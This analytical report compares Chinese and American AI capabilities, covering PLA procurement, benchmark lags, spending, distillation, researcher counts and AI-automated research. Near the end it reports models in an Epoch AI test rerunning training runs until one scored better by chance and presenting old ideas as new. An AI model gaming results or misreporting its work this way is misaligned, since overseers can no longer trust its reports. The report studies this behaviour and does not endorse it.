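A signed contract does not mean that the equipment works or that soldiers will use it. The PLA ordered autonomous underwater vehicles in 2020, for example, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not say whether such vehicles would change the undersea military balance, given their limited batteries and the weaknesses of computer vision. They also report that the PLA has struggled to obtain some of the data its weapons need, such as radar signatures for recognising targets, partly because it has little combat experience.

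Secret purchases also make a low count hard to interpret. The Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, awarded only four public AI contracts in the eight months of 2020. It may have had little interest in AI, or it may have kept its purchases secret. Public contracts probably give a better picture of maintenance, training and off-the-shelf drones than of the PLA's most important weapons.

Armed forces can also take decades to absorb new equipment. The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping phases: mechanisation (equipping units with vehicles and other modern platforms), "informatisation" (fighting with networks and precision weapons) and "intelligentisation" (using AI). Mechanisation became a priority in the 1980s. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* notes that Xi Jinping called in 2017 for the PLA to achieve basic mechanisation by 2020. In 2020 the PLA announced that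 it had done so, more than 30 years after it began. Informatisation dates from the 1990s, and the PLA aims to complete it by 2027.

Intelligentisation first appeared in a Chinese defence white paper in 2015. If it proceeded at the pace of mechanisation, it would not be complete until at least the mid-2040s. Software should spread faster than armoured vehicles because copying it costs almost nothing, but it still needs sensors, networks and trained people. Progress also varies within the PLA, so assigning the whole force a single application stage would hide differences between units. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote the China analyst Dean Cheng, who observed that some units had drones and data links while others were still replacing towed guns.

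The case for using contracts anyway is that the buyer has to spend money. Researchers can publish a paper on drone swarms even if the military has no interest in them, and a ministry can announce a fund that never raises its money. Fedasiuk and colleagues argue that a military that spends limited resources on a commercial product clearly considers it useful. That inference is fair for a finished product, but a contract for a prototype shows only that the buyer thought the idea worth testing.

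Later purchases are more informative than the first, because a military that is using a system needs to train operators, repair equipment and order more, and some of this appears in the notices. In 2020, the PLA's Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and information warfare, paid $630,000 for a drone simulation and training centre. It also bought drones and simulation systems from the company Lyncon for use in or near Lhasa, and public reports described the force experimenting with drones to resupply troops near the Indian border. McFaul and colleagues list three more military contracts for Lyncon in 2023 and 2024. The repeat business suggests that the PLA found the company's products useful, although the buyers and products may have differed between contracts.

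The best-documented case in the 2025 study of a new company's product reaching military use is the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone. Its maker, Sichuan Tengden, began in 2016 under a former designer of Chinese fighter aircraft. The Rocket Force has since bought the drone and flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state-owned sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. The drone was in use within nine years of the company's founding, but the flights don't show how much of the flying or target recognition it did without a human operator.

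## Chinese and American frontier models, 2023 to 2026

Analysts can measure the ability of the leading Chinese models directly once their makers release them, then check whether estimates based on budgets would have been accurate. From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese models reached each level of performance about seven months after the best American ones, although the Americans were spending roughly five to twelve times as much.

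### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that topped the index from 2023 through 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap in points varied much more. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, gives approximate values from Epoch's chart. The American lead was about 26 points in September 2023. It fell to about 3 in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had risen to about 9 by November 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 158.

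The US government runs its own tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

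p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight.

On CAISI's ability scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were more than 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as the eight-month-old GPT-5, so CAISI put the lag at eight months. In 2025, CAISI had also found that earlier DeepSeek models trailed American ones, and it reached the same conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November.

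### From points to months

CAISI estimated the eight-month lag by matching, which means finding the date when the leading country first had a model as good as the rival's. The other method is to divide the gap in points by the rate at which the frontier is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

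In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1. At 14 points a year, that 8.9-point gap equals a lag of about eight months. Matching Kimi to an earlier American model gives about seven months, because OpenAI's o3 had passed its score in April. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, the 5-point gap equals about four months. Matching gives about three months, because GPT-5.5, released in April, scored near 158 by Epoch's figures.

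Converting a gap in points into a lag in months can also give badly wrong results. Models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the 26-point gap of September 2023 would equal a lag of more than four years, but the longest lag Epoch AI measured was 14 months. The frontier rises in steps, so a single strong release can widen the gap by many points in a day without lengthening the lag. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models have been 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of seven months, but Epoch AI measured four.

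The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 159.4, and that uncertainty alone means Kimi K2 Thinking could be anywhere from five and a half to 12 months behind it. Epoch AI also found that the top score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, so a rival could halve the number of months it lags and still be about as many points behind.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run China Daily. The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which had put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March.

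These percentages are a poor measure of how far one model trails another in time. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 per cent on one mathematics test that had become too easy to separate them. On the hacking test, they scored 32 and 71 per cent. An analyst could report a gap of 3 per cent or more than 50 per cent between the same two models, depending on the test.

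### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends much on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using a set that included unpublished tests, which DeepSeek could not have trained on. CAISI is a government agency with a stake in the comparison, but it had committed to the tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

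The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched a four-month-old American model on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, which require planning and carrying out dozens of steps, it matched one that was nearly seven months old. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

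Kimi K3 produced the widest disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026, it beat the best American models in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk, who had led the 2021 study of Chinese military purchases, concluded that China had caught up. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind and probably six.

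A week later, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models were given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. These findings do not contradict Arena's coding results, because the institutes tested only hacking and had switched off the American models' safeguards.

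| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the index | 7 on average |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | 8 |
| CAISI, using DeepSeek's data | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's tests | 2 |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Open and closed models from any country | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open models on hacking tests | 4–7 |
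| Mowshowitz, *On Kimi K3* | July 2026 | Kimi K3 overall | 4 or more, probably 6 |

Estimates of the lag also depend on their date, because the lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a month every month until the next one. In early October, soon after a DeepSeek release, China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months. In November, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked two new American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second. By the end of that month, Ahmed (2026) was warning, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of a lag of up to nine months.

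### What each country spent

Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, a ratio of 12 to 1. These figures count money that outside investors put into AI companies, so they leave out what large firms such as Google and Alibaba spend on their own research and data centres. They also leave out most of DeepSeek's funding, which came from the hedge fund that owned it.

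Company spending gives a smaller ratio. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security intelligence firm Recorded Future, cites a projection of more than $320 billion in American capital spending on AI in 2025. The estimate for Chinese technology and telecoms companies that year is 490 billion yuan, or about $70 billion, so the ratio is between four and five to one. The two totals may not cover the same kinds of spending, and both include spending on things other than research. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese spenders, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings.

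National compute shares point to a similar ratio. In May 2025, Epoch AI's survey of large AI computing clusters found that about 75 per cent of their total performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a ratio of about five to one. The survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners may have been less willing to disclose theirs.

American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and expects them to be up to 17 times as powerful by 2027. A Chinese company can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that Chinese developers also smuggle chips and rent computers abroad. Rented computers count towards the host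 country's compute, so China's share of global compute understates what its developers can use.

The gap between individual companies can be larger than the gap between the countries. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

### How many months should the money buy?

A tenfold difference in spending sounds like a difference of many years, but American spending has grown so fast that it was a tenth of its present size quite recently. If spending grows by a factor of G each year, a rival that spends 1/r as much is where the leader was

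log(r) ÷ log(G) years ago.

In the Epoch AI figures for OpenAI used earlier, spending on compute grows 3.7-fold a year and training efficiency improves threefold. Suppose a model's capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. A rival that had to discover every method itself, at the pace its own spending allowed, would follow the American path with a delay set by G = 3.7. A rival that could use all of today's American methods would lack only the compute, so its delay would be set by the leader's combined growth, G = 3.7 × 3, or about 11.

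| American spending advantage | Lag if the rival works alone | Lag if the rival uses current American methods |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 to 1 | 21 months | 11 months |
| 12 to 1 | 23 months | 12 months |

The spending gap is therefore less surprising than it looks. If the ratio is five to one and methods are shared, the predicted lag is eight months, close to the measured average of seven. The calculation is rough because it applies one American company's growth to two countries, and an analyst who already knew the answer could choose the ratio that fits, much as the Pentagon's officials adjusted their exchange rate. But even with the smallest ratio, the middle column puts a rival working alone 15 months behind, about twice the measured lag.

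Diminishing returns, a common explanation for the small gap, explain the small difference in scores but not the short lag in months. If each doubling of spending adds the same few points, a rival with a fifth of the leader's spending is only 2.3 doublings behind. But the leader also had to double its spending for each step, so the time it took to get from the rival's level to its own depends on how fast its spending grew.

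### Cheaper engineering and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The table assumes that both countries get equally good results from the same compute and methods. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that some Chinese companies do better than that:

| Model | Released | Training compute, 10²⁴ operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (US) | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
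| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

xAI's Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored slightly lower. Ranking these models by training compute would have put R1 last, below GPT-4. The differences between American companies are also large. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, though Epoch calls its figures for both models speculative.

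The best-known evidence of low training costs in China is DeepSeek's claim to have trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, for less than $6 million. In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million GPU-hours that training took on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

DeepSeek's reported training cost of about $5.6 million is plausible for one successful training run, which is all it covers. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the cost of buying the chips. If DeepSeek divided its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, with 90 per cent for experiments and 10 per cent for final runs, the compute for the whole project would have cost about $56 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's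 servers had cost around $1.6 billion, though those servers also trained other models and served customers.

The $5.6 million covered one training run of DeepSeek's V3, while the American company budgets that newspapers compared it with covered years of research. A fairer comparison is with the training run for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which Epoch estimates used about eight times as much compute as V3. A March 2025 version of V3 scored 6.5 points higher than Sonnet, but nine months of ordinary progress should have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.3. Since the difference in compute was larger than that, DeepSeek's engineers seem to have been unusually efficient, although the estimate for Sonnet is speculative.

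Chinese models are also often cheaper to use. AISI found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost between 53 per cent less and 41 per cent more than an American model of similar ability. Prices are weak evidence about research costs, especially if Chinese state support lets developers sell at a loss.

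### Published methods and distillation

If Chinese developers use current American methods, they get some of them from open publication. American developers also draw on Chinese work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent American developers basing products on Chinese open models. The newsletter essay *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that have become central to the design of American models.

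Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a more contentious route. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a simple case at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen further. A developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it in many training runs.

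Companies can do this on a much larger scale. SCSP reports that Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 28 million of these to operators linked to Alibaba. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts, and it competes with the firms it accuses. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones through distillation and loopholes in export controls, and it would gain if the government acted on that argument.

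On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee made a similar charge, mentioned earlier, and the chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese models. The Record's account of that report adds that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well, so the models were evidently useful outside the tests, whatever the source of their abilities.

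Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, AsiaOne reports. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise calls it a widely accepted industry practice. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the training of competing models on their models' outputs.

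Sources disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing gives some support to the second view. Most of the narrowing on Epoch's index happened between September 2023 and January 2025, while the largest campaign that Anthropic described ran from April to June 2026. But the Shanghai experiment shows that Chinese developers were already distilling American models in 2024, so distillation could still have had a large effect. SCSP accepts that benchmark data can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

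Kimi K3's weak hacking results are also consistent with distillation. American companies block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer that trained on the outputs of their public models would collect few good examples of hacking. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking than into coding.

The distinction between distillation and domestic engineering matters for a forecast because the two would respond differently if the leader slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If American companies paused, the homegrown part would keep growing, while much of the other part would stall. An analyst who projected Chinese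 progress from Chinese spending, using the rate at which spending has produced capability so far, would be assuming that the American contribution would continue.

### Tests that flatter and models nobody can test

The gap between Chinese and American models may have narrowed less in capability than in benchmark scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, noted some brittleness in the model that suggested tuning to popular tests. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but Mowshowitz also thought that Kimi K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practice.

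New questions can help show whether a model has been tuned to existing tests. Gavin Leech, in *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, cites a model from the Chinese company 01.AI whose score fell by 8 percentage points on new test material. One model can't show that Chinese developers tune to tests more than American ones do. The DeepSeek evaluation is stronger evidence, because changing the tests increased the estimated lag from two months to eight. Part of that increase could come from DeepSeek picking tests on which its model happened to do well without special training.

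The choice of tests can therefore explain the shortest estimates of the lag, but it can't fully explain why the lag is so short. CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from tests that DeepSeek did not choose, and eight months is still short for a country with perhaps a fifth of the compute.

All these measurements cover only released models. An Axios report of November 24, 2026 described models inside Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than their public ones. If American companies finished their models three months before release and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, a measured lag of six months would mean an actual lag of nine. Chinese companies or state laboratories may also hold models back, and public tests would not detect them. Analysts have to estimate the capability of unreleased models from inputs such as research funding and the number of researchers.

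### Scoring two forecasts from 2025

On May 8, 2025, Recorded Future published an assessment that reviewed government and private funding, regulation, talent, the spread of the technology, model performance and compute. It estimated from public rankings that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. That estimate was good, since a DeepSeek model released at the end of May scored 141.8 on Epoch's index, a level OpenAI's o1 had passed about five months earlier.

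Its forecasts have done fairly well so far:

| Forecast in May 2025 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The lag was shortening | Wrong at first: seven to eight months by November 2025. About three to six months in July 2026, and perhaps longer since |
| Chinese models might lead at times or in some sectors | Right: Kimi K3 led Arena's front-end coding tests in July 2026 |
| China was unlikely to overtake the United States lastingly by 2030 | Still open, with American models first in November 2026 |

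The second forecast was only that Chinese models might sometimes lead, which was easy to get right. An analyst who predicted that the lag would stay at three to six months would have been about as accurate on the first forecast.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a bolder forecast at about the same time, that China would match American models that year. By November, the gap on Epoch's index had grown to about 9 points, and CAISI judged the best Chinese model to be behind. The commentary also argued that America's larger stock of compute mattered more than benchmark scores, and that claim has held up better.

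Both forecasts came out a few months after DeepSeek-R1, when the gap in scores was near its smallest. Extending a straight line through the gaps in September 2023 and January 2025 would have put China ahead by March 2025. The American advantage in compute was a good reason to doubt that projection, and Recorded Future's longer-range forecast relied partly on that advantage.

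## Counting AI researchers in China, and research done by AI

By the broader counts, China now educates more of the world's leading AI researchers than the United States does, though the United States is slightly ahead among the very best. These counts measure research effort less well than they used to, because AI has begun to do part of the research. By August 2026, Anthropic was letting its model Claude lead about a quarter of its AI research and development.

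### Who counts as a top researcher?

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so analysts count people who leave a public record. They usually start with the author lists of leading conferences, which cover every country in the same way, then use CVs or publication databases to find where the authors studied and where they work. Graduate numbers are available sooner, but they include people who later leave the country or the field. For a single company, the best source may be the author lists of its papers.

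The think tank MacroPolo counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. MacroPolo (2020) found that nearly a third of top-tier researchers had taken their first degree in China, and that most of them had then moved to the United States to study or work. The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.: Talent* reports a later count, using data from 2022, in which almost half had taken their first degree in China and about 18 per cent in the United States.

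Those shares are for roughly the top 20 per cent of researchers. MacroPolo also picked out the top 2 per cent, of whom 28 per cent had first degrees from the United States and 26 per cent from China, according to TMTPost's *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race*. So China produced more than two and a half times as many researchers as the United States in the larger group, but slightly fewer in the smaller group. Whether researchers are counted by where they studied or where they work matters as much as the cut-off. Only 12 per cent of the smaller group worked in China in 2022, less than half the share that had studied there.

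*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute, instead counts anyone who had published in one of 15 leading venues for AI research. It reports that the United States trained about 30 per cent of these researchers until 2016 and has trained less than 20 per cent since 2020. It also reports that the United States has kept fewer of them since 2009, while China has sharply increased both the number it trains and the number who stay.

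| Count | Who is included | How a researcher is assigned to a country | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo, 2019 data | Top 20% | First degree | China nearly a third |
| MacroPolo, 2022 data | Top 20% | First degree | China almost half, US about 18% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 data | Top 2% | First degree | US 28%, China 26% |
| MacroPolo, 2022 data | Top 2% | Workplace | China 12% |
| NSDPI, 2024 | Authors in 15 venues | Training | US about 30% until 2016, under 20% since 2020 |

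These results are all shares, but a forecast requires the total number of researchers. NSDPI describes the American supply of top researchers as declining, but a falling share doesn't prove that the number is falling. If the world's pool had tripled since 2016, a fall from 30 to 20 per cent would mean the United States was training twice as many as before.

The sources also seem to disagree about whether Chinese researchers stay in America. *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (MIT Technology Review, 2024) reports that they increasingly remain in China, while *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found "enduring American strength in AI, built on Chinese talent". These findings can both be true, because the researchers who moved to America years ago may mostly still be there while fewer of today's graduates follow them.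 What American companies can do now depends partly on the older group, and the graduates who stay in China affect what companies there can do later.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

National counts don't show how many people it takes to build a frontier model. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) comes closer to an answer. It uses OpenAlex, a free database of publications, to trace the careers of everyone credited on the first five research papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Their June 2026 Hoover Institution update added two more papers.

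| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Credited on every paper | 31 | 31 |

In the 2025 study, 86 authors had been at institutions both in China and abroad, and four had never been at a Chinese one. Of the 49 people with American ties, 31 had spent only one year in the United States, and nine had stayed for five years or more. These 49 were also the most cited, averaging about twice as many citations as DeepSeek's authors as a whole. Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave, and that China no longer depends on American training.

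Fewer than 223 people did the technical work. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model listed 197 authors: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data labelling, 17 in business and compliance, and two in mixed roles. The R1 paper listed 18 core contributors.

A team of about 150 researchers and engineers would be only half of one per cent of the AI researchers in a country that had 30,000. The national total could double or halve without changing what such a team could do. A state could staff a secret project of this size without a noticeable dip in its published research.

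A small team is not enough by itself. Japan's ICOT had fewer than 200 researchers over ten years, and few people wanted its machines. DeepSeek's team was not unusually small for the work, since OpenAI listed 265 authors on the safety document for its o1 model. DeepSeek's researchers also had expensive equipment. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the company's server costs comes to more than $10 million for each researcher and engineer, though not all of the servers were for research.

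The update keeps all 223 earlier authors, including any who have left, and adds new ones, so the total can never fall. The growth to 356 therefore does not measure hiring either. An analyst who used 60 per cent as the yearly growth of DeepSeek's research staff would be making the kind of error that changes a forecast most.

### Missing profiles, mistaken identities and silence

Of the 223 authors in the first study, 11 had no OpenAlex profile and another 10 had a profile without any institution. Those 10 averaged fewer than five publications each, so they were probably junior staff. One more author is missing from the total, and the published figures don't show why. By 2026, the careers of 85 authors, nearly a quarter of the total, were unknown. If all 85 had spent their whole careers in China, the homegrown share would be 65 per cent, and if none had, it would be 41 per cent. In the 2025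 study, the equivalent range was 50 to 60 per cent.

Some of the career histories attributed to DeepSeek's authors may belong to other people. Many Chinese researchers share a name, and a database can easily merge their records. The American organisations that OpenAlex linked to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and FuelCell Energy, although AI researchers do sometimes work on medicine or energy. The study also records Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, whereas published profiles describe a career in China.

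Merged profiles would add foreign institutions and citations that the DeepSeek authors never had, so the true share who never left China is probably higher than 55 per cent. The errors also weaken Zegart and Johnston's finding, based on an average of 61 publications per author, that the staff were more experienced than the press had reported.

The figures for people credited on every paper also seem inconsistent. The total is 31 in both the 2025 study and the update, and anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people. Yet in the 2025 study, 14 of the 28 with known careers had never been at a foreign institution, compared with only 10 of the 31 in the update. It is more likely that the database or the rules for including authors changed than that several of these people suddenly moved abroad.

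These studies are possible only because DeepSeek publishes long author lists. A researcher who stops publishing disappears from the count, but the disappearance can be informative. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in journals. He wrote to Stalin, correctly warning that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

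When researchers stop publishing, the reason is harder to infer in AI, because they also stop when they join a company that guards its methods, become managers or change fields. An analyst needs to know how many usually stop. Suppose 40 people in a country work on a speciality and a tenth of them stop publishing in a normal year. If each decided independently, the chance of 12 or more stopping in the same year would be about one in 2,600. But researchers don't decide independently, and one company that hires a whole laboratory would produce the same pattern. If 12 did stop, the analyst would have to check whether they had joined a company, whether their students were still publishing on the subject, and whether their institute had started buying more computers.

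### When AI does part of the research

Even a perfect count of researchers would now miss the research done by AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI does and how well people oversee it.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated AI's role in its own research and development. The company collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI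 does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Epoch AI devised the scale for its own list of more than sixty research tasks. By Anthropic's grading, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In August it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

A company that uses its own model to grade its model's contribution may overestimate that contribution. The rise since February may also overstate the underlying change, because many tasks could have crossed the threshold from collaborating to leading at about the same time.

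The 26 per cent doesn't translate directly into extra researchers. If it were a share of staff time, and Claude took over that work entirely while the rest took as long as before, the same staff would do about 1.35 times as much work. Claude also helps with most of the rest, so the true figure could be much higher, but the estimate doesn't include the time that help saves.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

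OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users about $23,000. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, as much as many researchers earn in a year, though OpenAI's own cost is below list price. An analyst who counted only OpenAI's staff would leave out this input.

In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with such measures. It added that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

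### Is research really going faster?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure AI's effect on the pace of AI progress. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

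Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the growth since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR thought that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

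The published evidence for a doubling is therefore moderate. METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. Outsiders would have struggled to detect the change on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump in capability and no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only after adding Anthropic's unreleased models.

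In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could do research without people, and the results were poor. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. Human researchers had recently published such a technique, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, but this fell to 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

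Both models also exaggerated. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups presented old or useless ideas as new. Two newer models that had prior knowledge of the human method still failed to match it, so the difficulty lay partly in carrying out an idea, not only in having one. Epoch AI's test, *InnovationEval*, has so far covered only one discovery, but other evidence agrees with it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies. In November, *Our latest work*, also from Epoch AI, reported that none of six models, including the two strongest public ones, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own office.

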